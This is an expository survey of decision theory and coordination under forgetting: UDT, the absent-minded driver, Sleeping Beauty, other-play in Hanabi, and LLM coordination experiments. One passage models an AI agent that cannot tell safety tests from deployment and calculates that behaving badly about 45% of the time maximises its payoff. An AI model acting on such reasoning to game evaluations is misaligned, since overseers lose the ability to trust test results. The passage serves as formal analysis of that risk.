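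The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. If every interchangeable player shifts a tiny probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes. The shift therefore improves the team's shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it was locally optimal. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good strategy. In Fallenstein's problem with a million people, "everyone answers H" is also locally optimal in this sense.

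The taxis' strategy is also fragile if both can change. If one starts going to work 60% of the time, going home is worth 1.6 to the other and going to work only 1.4, so the other should always go home. Except in certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy withstands small joint changes only if it involves no randomising. To see how common fragile strategies are, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination, and made 20 attempts to find the best shared strategy in each. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. When the highest payoffs always went to players who all chose the same action, the best strategy they found never involved randomising.

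The AA/BB game belongs to this last kind, and tossing a fair coin is a poor way to play it. If both people pick A with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1/2, when they match half the time. They match 52% of the time at p = 0.6 and 82% at p = 0.9. Any shared lean therefore helps, and always picking the favoured letter is best. This supports Nesov's suggestion that M might need only a slight reason to favour one side. But people who treat the two letters alike have no such lean unless something, such as a message, breaks the tie. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) notes that, in a single game without communication, the only way to treat two actions alike is to choose each with probability 1/2.

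Sometimes a team should choose a policy that isn't one of the best. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. The payoff is 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Ten policies tie for best, one for each robot that could choose b. If the robots share a strategy and randomise between b and c, exactly one robot will choose b at most 38.7% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a.

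### Strangers and levers

People who share only their values are in a similar position, since nothing ensures that they break ties alike. They usually solve this with a convention, such as driving on the right, or with an option that stands out to everyone, often called a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling, for example, asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should go to meet. A focal point depends on a shared sense of what stands out.

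Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, consider what players can do without shared names or landmarks. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and both win 1 if they pull the same one. If they can't tell the levers apart, they can only choose at random, which has an expected value of 0.1. Now suppose that one lever gives 0.9 instead of 1. They still can't tell the other nine apart, so choosing among those has an expected value of 1/9, or about 0.11. Both players should pull the lever that gives 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify.

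If the policies are all pairs of pulls, SUDT returns the nine in which both people pull the same lever worth 1. It leaves out the lever worth 0.9, which two strangers should pull. This ranking is correct for someone who controls both players but poor advice for someone who controls only one. Describing the problem differently fixes this. If neither player can distinguish the nine equal levers, each has only two options, to pull one of the nine at random or to pull the odd one out. If both players choose the same option, the first is worth about 0.11 and the second 0.9, so SUDT correctly picks the second. Its answer therefore depends on how the person stating the problem describes the options, as well as on the outcome function they choose.

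*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition under which symmetry alone can select an equilibrium. It groups equilibria that renaming would turn into one another. If exactly one group has a single member, that member is the focal point. In the lever game, the nine equal levers form one group and the lever worth 0.9 forms its own, so the 0.9 lever is the focal point. In the AA/BB game, AA and BB form a single group of two, so symmetry doesn't select either.

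#### Training with scrambled names

Hu and colleagues turned the lever argument into other-play, a method for training artificial agents. In self-play, an agent practises with the partner it will later play with, and the two can develop arbitrary conventions. Other-play randomly swaps names that make no difference to the game, independently for each partner. A convention that depends on those names stops working, so the agents have to find a policy that succeeds without it.

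Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share information through limited hints. The highest possible score is 25. The researchers scrambled the colours, since swapping them doesn't change the game. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired agents from separate training runs.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
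|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with a card-prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play agents are excellent with familiar partners and nearly useless with new ones. Other-play closes much of this gap, but training the agent to also predict whether a card is playable closes slightly more on its own, so colour conventions were only part of the problem. The prediction task encourages the agent to rely on what the hints reveal.

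In a small preliminary trial, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an agent trained by other-play and one with a leading self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks of cards, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two.

### Ties that symmetry leaves in place

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method that independent designers can agree on. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that only one policy is best under the method's own scoring. Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

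The players can only pull at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating the lever they just pulled or both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they pull at random again. When both players use the same plan, they earn 0 on average in the first round and 1 in the second whenever their first pulls matched, so either plan is worth 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the value falls to −0.5. If half the players in a group use each plan, they average 0 across random pairings.

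In Hanabi, other-play agents score over eight points lower with new partners than with familiar ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain part of this gap.

They repaired other-play by adding a tie-break. Each player trains several policies and uses a neural network with random weights to assign a number to every possible record of play. Both players generate the weights from the same seed. Before computing the numbers, the procedure replaces each name with the order in which it first appears, so players who use different names still get the same result. Each player then keeps the policy with the highest average number.

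For each of two lever games, the researchers trained 320 policies and divided them into ten sets of 32. They applied the tie-break to up to 32 policies at a time and repeated the test with 20 seeds. Separate runs produced incompatible policies without the tie-break, but the policies selected with it appeared compatible and scored close to the theoretical maximum.

Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with a tie-break is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it, which they took as a sign that the formalisation was wrong. Research on coordination between strangers tries to avoid arbitrary agreements made in advance, and a shared random seed is such an agreement. Choosing a tie-breaking rule can also create another tie, because many rules would work equally well if everyone used them. Copies of one program avoid this regress because they inherit the rule with the rest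 of the code. Strangers need some other common ground, such as a shared preference for simplicity, which might lead both players to repeat a successful pull.

A tie-break can only choose among the policies with the highest score. In the other lever game, one player has an extra task in a third round, which gives the two players different roles. The policies that score best in other-play have one particular player change levers if the first pulls don't match. Which player should change seems arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both randomise again. But that policy scores lower in other-play, so no tie-break can select it. They propose letting designers share only high-level ideas, not details such as code or seeds, and they admit that the boundary between the two is vague.

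### Conventions that seem natural

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests whether language models can recognise when they have no shared convention. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by leaving a light on or off. Their shared payoff is 10 if Bob guesses the animal correctly and −10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can instead remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which deducts 5 from their payoff and guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also stop for a small reward. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, each worth 10 if both players follow it. If Alice and Bob each pick one independently at random and Bob always guesses, they average 0, so Alice should remove the wall when they have no shared convention.

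Most of the models scored well below 5 with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called this the natural convention. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did find the safe policy.

The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Knowing that the other player is a copy helps only if the copies break ties in the same way, and these models didn't do so reliably.

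Alphabetical order was no more dependable. Some agents put "on" before "off" and so matched "on" with "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so matched "off" with "cat". The order of the animals also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. In a similar game where the agents agreed on the order, they coordinated almost perfectly.

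Salience can cause trouble even when there is no tie. In another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if everyone had followed it.

Hayler and colleagues then used a short written principle to instruct the models to avoid any convention they could replace with an equivalent one. The models now consistently removed the wall and earned the safe 5. The principle reduced the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the models too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that agents following this principle never committed to a target, while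 a rule based on salience kept agents apart even in tasks that required them to meet.

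## Decision problems with forgetting, 1997 to 2026

Game theorists already had a way to state problems like Fallenstein's. On 25 February 2014, Slepnev replied to *SUDT* with *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, posted under the name cousin_it (2014). Slepnev wrote that the problems in *SUDT* are equivalent to games with a single player who forgets.

Such a game is a tree that branches from a root to end points, each of which has a utility. At some branching points chance picks the branch with fixed probabilities, and at the others the player picks it. Game theorists group the player's decision points into information sets. She knows which set she is in, but not which point within it. An information set is therefore what SUDT calls a situation. A game has imperfect recall if the player can't always work out from her information set what she knew and did earlier.

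An SUDT problem can be written as a tree in which chance first picks the world ω. The player then chooses an action for each situation on the list, one after another, without knowing the world or remembering her earlier choices. Her choices along a path form a complete policy π, and the end point has the utility of o(ω, π). In Dai's number game, for example, the two copies become one player who chooses an action for "1", forgets her choice, and then chooses an action for "2".

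In the mugging, the tree needs a decision point on tails to represent Omega's simulation of the player, although Omega asks nothing there. Slepnev noted that not everyone is comfortable with including this point. His model solves the charity problem without using the deciders' probability of 0.9, because it never uses the probability of being at one point in an information set rather than another.

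Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an interpretation from 1957 in which the player is an organisation instead of a single forgetful person. Its members share the same interests and act at different times, each following instructions the organisation gave out in advance.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein built their paper around a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

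He has one situation, "at an exit", and two actions. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. SUDT as Fallenstein defined it compares only these two policies and recommends continuing. But he could also toss a coin at each exit, which is worth 1.25 on average. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

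4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In terms of the probability of leaving, q = 1 − p, the driver's formula becomes 1 + 2q − 3q², which is also the formula for Schwarz's two perfect duplicates in separate rooms.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tossed a coin in the bar to decide between always leaving and always continuing, his expected payoff would only be an average of 0 and 1, the payoffs of those two plans. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh randomising can beat every definite plan only if some path passes through the same information set more than once.

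In a comment on Slepnev's post, Scott Garrabrant pointed out that Slepnev had assumed, without saying so, that the agent can randomise afresh at each decision. Garrabrant doubted that every agent can. If Omega simulates a deterministic program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the program won't pick, the program can't win the dollar without an outside source of randomness. Slepnev thought it reasonable to let the driver toss a coin at each exit, and he edited the post to state the assumption.

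SUDT can include the randomness by making it part of the world. Suppose the driver rolls a die at each exit. There are 36 worlds, one for each pair of rolls, and six situations, one for each number he might see. Of the 64 policies, the best are the fifteen that have him leave on exactly two numbers, and each is worth 4/3. It doesn't matter which of these he follows, because he would leave at each exit with probability 1/3 even if he used different pairs of numbers at the two exits.

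### Second thoughts at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. At an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. But his reasoning is circular, because if he is someone who leaves at exits, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

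Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit on two thirds of his trips and the first exit on all of them. At an exit, it is therefore natural for him to give probability 3/5 to the first and 2/5 to the second. If he keeps those probabilities and reconsiders his whole policy, continuing with probability p is worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

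This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who follows the new policy at every exit averages only 1 per trip. The new policy also changes his beliefs, since he now reaches the second exit less often. With the new beliefs he prefers p = 1/2, and further rounds of revision bring him to p = 4/9. That policy is the best one given the beliefs it produces, but it averages about 1.19 per trip, less than the 1.33 he planned for.

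The driver gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, because he could be at either exit on those trips. He then assumes that his choice settles what he does at both exits, which counts those trips a second time. The updaters among Fallenstein's million people make the same mistake.

He wants the same things throughout, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, so neither a change of preference nor a surprise can explain his change of mind. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue that the considerations when planning and when acting differ, but that this produces no inconsistency or paradox. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the driver only appears to have a reason to go back on his plan.

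### One exit at a time

The driver can justify his original plan at the exit if he considers changing only his present choice. He assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit, and he still gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit.

If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second, where his plan is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to change the probabilities in his plan.

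The driver expected a payoff of 4/3 in the bar and expects 8/5 at an exit, although he has learned nothing that he didn't foresee. The difference comes from averaging over exits instead of trips. Trips that reach the second exit count twice and are worth 2 on average, while the others are worth 0.

#### Thirders and halfers

The driver's probability of 3/5 is a self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. They usually argue about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. Thirders think that when she wakes she should assign heads a probability of 1/3, and halfers think she should assign it 1/2.

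| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Thirders give equal weight to wakings that were equally likely to occur. Halfers say that Sleeping Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. They keep the probability of heads at 1/2 and divide the probability of tails between the two days she wakes if the coin lands tails.

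The driver's 3/5 is the thirder answer. A halfer would keep the probability of a trip that reaches only one exit at 1/3 and of a trip that reaches both at 2/3, and would split the 2/3 equally between the two exits, so the probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Leaving now is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. A halfer who reconsiders one act at a time therefore prefers to continue for certain, which departs from the best plan.

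#### The general result

When the driver compared leaving now with continuing now, he held everything but his present act fixed, as a follower of CDT does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit Piccione and Rubinstein with proving that the match in his case is general. If the agent meets only exact copies of herself, CDT with thirder beliefs permits every ex ante optimal policy. Jessica Taylor stated the result for UDT in 2016. Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the exact condition in 2022. CDT with thirder beliefs permits a policy if and only if, for every action, the slope of expected utility under the prior is zero or negative as the agent begins to shift her policy towards that action.

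One can see why from the driver. Suppose he follows p and considers acting differently once. His thirder belief in the first exit is 1/(1 + p), and continuing there gains him 4 − 3p compared with leaving. His belief in the second exit is p/(1 + p), and continuing there costs him 3. Overall, continuing is better than leaving by

(4 − 3p − 3p) / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the policy's value as judged in the bar. The denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. As in the proof by Emmons and colleagues, a tiny increase in p almost never changes more than one act, so its effect is the sum of the effects of single changes, which thirder beliefs weight in the right proportions.

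The converse fails, because a slope of zero or less doesn't guarantee the best policy. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, he should always continue. But if his policy is always to leave, he is certain that he is at the first exit, and continuing just this once would get him 0 instead of 1, because he would leave at the second. So CDT with thirder beliefs permits him to leave, although he gets half of what he would get by always continuing. His policy is a local optimum, and he does better only if he raises his probability of continuing above 1/2.

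The thirder calculation can confirm that the driver at the exit has no reason to depart from the best policy, but it can't always identify that policy.

### Armstrong's decisions without self-locating probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) argues that self-locating probability is the wrong tool for these problems. If Sleeping Beauty repeats the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of her wakings follow heads. Long-run frequencies therefore support a probability of either a half or a third, depending on whether one counts experiments or wakings.

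Her behaviour doesn't reveal the answer either, because a follower of EDT who accepts halving will generally make the same choices as a follower of CDT who accepts thirding. In the driver's problem, an EDT halfer treats his choice as evidence of what he does at both exits and leaves the probabilities of the different trips unchanged. He therefore rates each policy at 4p − 3p² and picks p = 2/3. CDT with thirding permits the same policy.

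Armstrong's theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, the agent's utilities and the fact that her copies are identical, all of which both camps accept. It also requires her to say how much she cares about the copies. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin fell tails. If she wants the highest total for all her wakings, she should pay up to 67 cents, as a thirder would, because on tails she buys two winning tickets. If she wants the highest average, she should pay up to 50 cents, as a halfer would. She can choose either price without adopting the thirder's or the halfer's belief.

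Armstrong derives such decisions from a few principles. One is that an agent can commit to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something else. Another is that if two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should make the same decisions in both, however the problems arose. The second principle extends the conclusion to copies who never shared a past in which they could have made a commitment.

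Under these principles, Yudkowsky's 20 copies in green and red rooms should refuse the deal, since accepting it has an expected value of −$20 beforehand. Armstrong also notes that an agent's decision depends on how much responsibility she takes for a joint choice. A copy in a green room could raise her probability of heads to 0.9 or keep it at 0.5. She could also take responsibility for the whole gain or loss, or only for her share, which is one eighteenth if the coin lands heads and half if it lands tails.

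| Probability of heads | Value of accepting, whole responsibility | Value of accepting, divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5.60 | −$2.00 |
| 0.5 | −$20.00 | −$12.67 |

As with the charity, updating and dividing responsibility together give the same verdict as the calculation made in advance. The −$2 is the original −$20 divided by 10, the expected number of copies in green rooms. Doing neither gives −$20 again. A copy who only updates wrongly accepts. A copy who only divides responsibility correctly refuses, but only by luck. If the stakes were reversed, so that the copies together gained $52 on heads and lost $12 on tails, they should accept, but she would value the deal at −$1.56 and refuse.

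Suppose that the deal goes ahead only if every copy in a green room accepts it. If all the others accept, a thirder copy correctly expects her own acceptance to gain the $5.60 compared with refusing. CDT with thirder beliefs therefore permits a policy on which everyone accepts. It also permits one on which everyone refuses, because a copy who accepts alone changes nothing. Only a comparison of the two policies shows that refusing is better by $20.

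The two principles above cover identical agents. For agents who differ, Armstrong adds "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. He regards the resulting theory as the version of UDT for problems with self-locating beliefs.

### Predictors as simulations

A follower of CDT usually takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if the predictor works by simulating her, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose she gives each a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. By Cooper and colleagues' calculation, taking one box is then better by

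0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these sums, a probability of just over 1 in 1,001 that she is the simulation is enough. Unlike a follower of UDT, she doesn't have to treat herself as choosing for both copies at once. She thinks she controls either the prediction or the real choice, and isn't sure which.

A predictor who is right only 75% of the time can fit the same account. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The problem then has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. Halfers put the agent's probability of being in the simulation at 1/4, and thirders put it at 1/3. With the thirder figure, taking one box is better by about $332,667. Multiplying this by 1.5, the average number of times the agent chooses, gives $499,000. This is the difference between the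 expected values of the two policies in advance, which are $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

#### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends to links that don't come from a known simulation. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora has taken a drug that makes her forget, and she chooses on two separate wakings. Defecting on either counts as defection.

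Dorothea can randomise, and she thinks that her policy is evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This matches what Theodora would do if, on each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, plus the real one. Under thirder beliefs, Dorothea therefore gives probability 1/7 to being real and 6/7 to being in a simulation.

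She then considers one choice at a time. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is in a simulation, she gains 3 by cooperating whenever her vote changes Theodora's decision and Theodora also cooperates on the other waking. CDT permits three policies: defecting, cooperating with probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with probability of about 0.88. Judged in advance, a policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives these values.

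| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value in advance | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

CDT permits Dorothea's best policy, as the general result implies, but it also permits her worst, 0.36. The slope is zero there because the value is at its minimum. If Dorothea expects to follow that policy, she is indifferent between her two acts and has no reason to move away from it.

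#### Links that no simulation reproduces

A fixed number of simulations can model Theodora exactly only if F can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. Some simple links fail this test. Suppose a predictor always cooperates with someone who randomises evenly and never cooperates with someone who always defects. If the predictor sees only a finite number of simulated choices, an even randomiser will sometimes defect in all of them, and the predictor then can't tell her apart from someone who always defects.

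In a second version of the example, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and F contains a square root. Cooper and colleagues handle such cases in two ways. If F is continuous, so that small changes in Dorothea's policy never make Theodora's policy jump, they can approximate F as closely as they like by using more simulations. As the approximation improves, the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the real one.

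If F is also differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, they can replace the simulations by weighting Dorothea's probability of being each person by how strongly that person's policy responds to a small change in hers. In the second version, one choice of weights gives her a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora on one of her wakings. Cooperating is then better by 1/6, and always cooperating is her best policy. They prove that CDT with beliefs weighted this way permits every ex ante optimal policy as long as F is differentiable.

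These numbers are less clearly beliefs. Another construction in the paper gives the same drugged Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself. In the first construction, adding a fourth simulation that Theodora ignores on each waking would change Dorothea's probability from 1/7 to 1/9. None of this affects which policies CDT permits, but a belief about who one is ought to depend on more than how someone chose to model the problem. The probabilities behave more like weights that make the calculation give the right result, and Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies.

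They also let Dorothea identify with someone whose observations differ from hers. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, an agent who looks at her feet knows which twin she is. CDT then tells her to defect, even if her choice is still linked to her twin's. Dai's number game, in which copies with different inputs had to coordinate, raised the same difficulty for UDT1. For problems with several observations, Cooper and colleagues check the policy for one observation at a time and hold the rest fixed, so poor local optima can again pass the check.

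The method fails when the link is discontinuous. For example, a predictor might reward people for cooperating with a probability of exactly 0.5 but give nothing for 0.499. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous link, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT permit the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and regard her act as making the same act by that copy more likely. Second, she must give no probability to being in a position that can't arise. SUDT can handle discontinuous links because its outcome function can assign any outcome to any policy.

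### The cost of finding the best policy

The driver's problem came down to maximising 4p − 3p². *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how every finite problem with forgetting reduces to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of the player's actions. Conversely, one can turn the maximisation of any polynomial over such probabilities into a decision problem with forgetting.

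This makes the best policy hard to compute. Given a target value, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches the target or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin. No known method solves all NP-complete problems in time that grows only as a power of their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even finding a policy close to the best is therefore hard.

Researchers often look instead for a CDT equilibrium, a policy that no single change of act improves under thirder beliefs. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. Standard methods can find an approximate one by repeatedly adjusting a starting policy to raise its expected payoff.

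Tewolde and colleagues built a set of test problems and compared methods on 61 of them. Some represent safety tests of AI agents. In a small example, a tester may run an agent in simulation up to twice before deploying it, and the agent can't tell a test from deployment. It gets 10 for bad behaviour once deployed, 1 for good behaviour, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Suppose the tester goes ahead with each possible test with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

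(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2, but it is also a CDT equilibrium, because an agent that behaved well only once would probably fail the next test.

Other problems resemble the game Battleship, but the player forgets every shot that missed. They represent systems that must delete private information, such as a medical program that has to forget which people it found unsuitable as blood donors. The remaining problems have random trees and payoffs.

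One of the methods was Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes. Gradient descent changes the policy in the direction that raises expected utility, in steps whose size the user sets, and AMSGrad adjusts the step size as it runs. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the current policy, then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Regret matching+ also resets negative totals to zero.

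| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which no method found a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi didn't finish on any simulation problem with more than about 100,000 points in its tree, or on any other problem with more than about 20,000. On one simulation problem with about 3,000 points, it took 61 seconds to find the policy that regret matching found in 0.26 seconds. AMSGrad converged most often, but the researchers tried 27 settings for it on each problem and kept the best, whereas regret matching has no settings to adjust.

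In the main-text results from Tewolde and colleagues, the faster methods found the best policy on every problem that Gurobi finished. But on a random problem with about 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while none of the faster methods typically got above 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best.

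How much this matters depends on where the search starts. Fallenstein's million people would be stuck if they all began by answering H. But a search that started from random policies would almost certainly reach the best one, because small improvements lead towards H only when everyone is already nearly certain to answer H.

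## Whether to follow the plan after learning which world is actual

An agent who has found the best policy still has to carry it out, and in cases where UDT and its rivals disagree, she may know that doing so will leave her worse off. Nesov's agent, for example, has heard that the coin fell tails. She can accept that the policy had the highest expected utility before the toss and still ask why she should follow it now.

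### No binding and no regret

An agent who updates can have reason to pay not to learn something. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless she pays them $1 to keep quiet. A follower of EDT pays because she foresees that once she knows the contents, she will take both boxes, since her choice will no longer be evidence about whether the box contains $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects $989,999 from paying and then taking only the opaque box, and $11,000 from not paying.

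An agent who follows the best policy keeps her dollar. She takes only the opaque box whatever the experimenters tell her, and expects $990,000. If they tell her that it is empty, which happens 1% of the time, she leaves with nothing. Extra information can't lower the value of her best policy, because she can always ignore it, assuming nobody treats her differently for having listened. She doesn't need a contract like Nesov's either, since she would pay Omega without one.

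She also doesn't come to regret her policy. She ranks policies by the prior, which her observations don't change, so her ranking is the same before the toss, after it and a year later. She may wish the coin had fallen the other way, but not that she had followed a different policy. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* accordingly presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency. In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, says that agents following CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory if they could choose a procedure for later problems, whereas an agent following FDT would keep it.

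This kind of stability doesn't prove that a theory is correct, because a bad rule could also recommend itself. Demski allows that FDT may not be the only theory that passes this test.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose an agent's prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by the prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that MacAskill has left out the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to prefer. If the prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favourite, always choosing avocado would be right 60% of the time, but this policy would be right every time. It is therefore the better policy under the prior, and she would follow it by eating hummus.

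### The version of the agent that nobody runs

In *SUDT*, Fallenstein argues for following the plan by using the idea of an l-zombie, or logical zombie, rather than by appealing to what the agent would have wanted earlier. An l-zombie is a possible conscious experience that nothing in the physical world produces. Suppose that, in the problem with a million people, the coin falls tails and Omega picks someone else. Then nobody has the experience of being this agent and hearing Omega's question. But her reasoning is a computation with a definite output for that input, just as a sum has an answer even if nobody works it out. The person Omega picked reasons the same way and gives the same answer.

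Suppose this reasoning includes the step "I am having this experience, so Omega has asked me, so the coin almost certainly fell heads." It includes that step whether or not anyone runs the computation. If the coin fell tails, the person Omega picked takes the same step, answers H, and the world ends. The agent can't decide to update only when she is real, because the l-zombie's reasoning would include the same check and reach the same result. Fallenstein concludes that she should allow for the possibility that she is an l-zombie whose decision still affects the real world, so she can't ignore the worlds in which Omega picked someone else.

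The argument doesn't require l-zombies to exist. If every possible experience occurs somewhere, the agent whom Omega asks in another world is as real as anyone, and Fallenstein thinks this makes the case for considering her even stronger.

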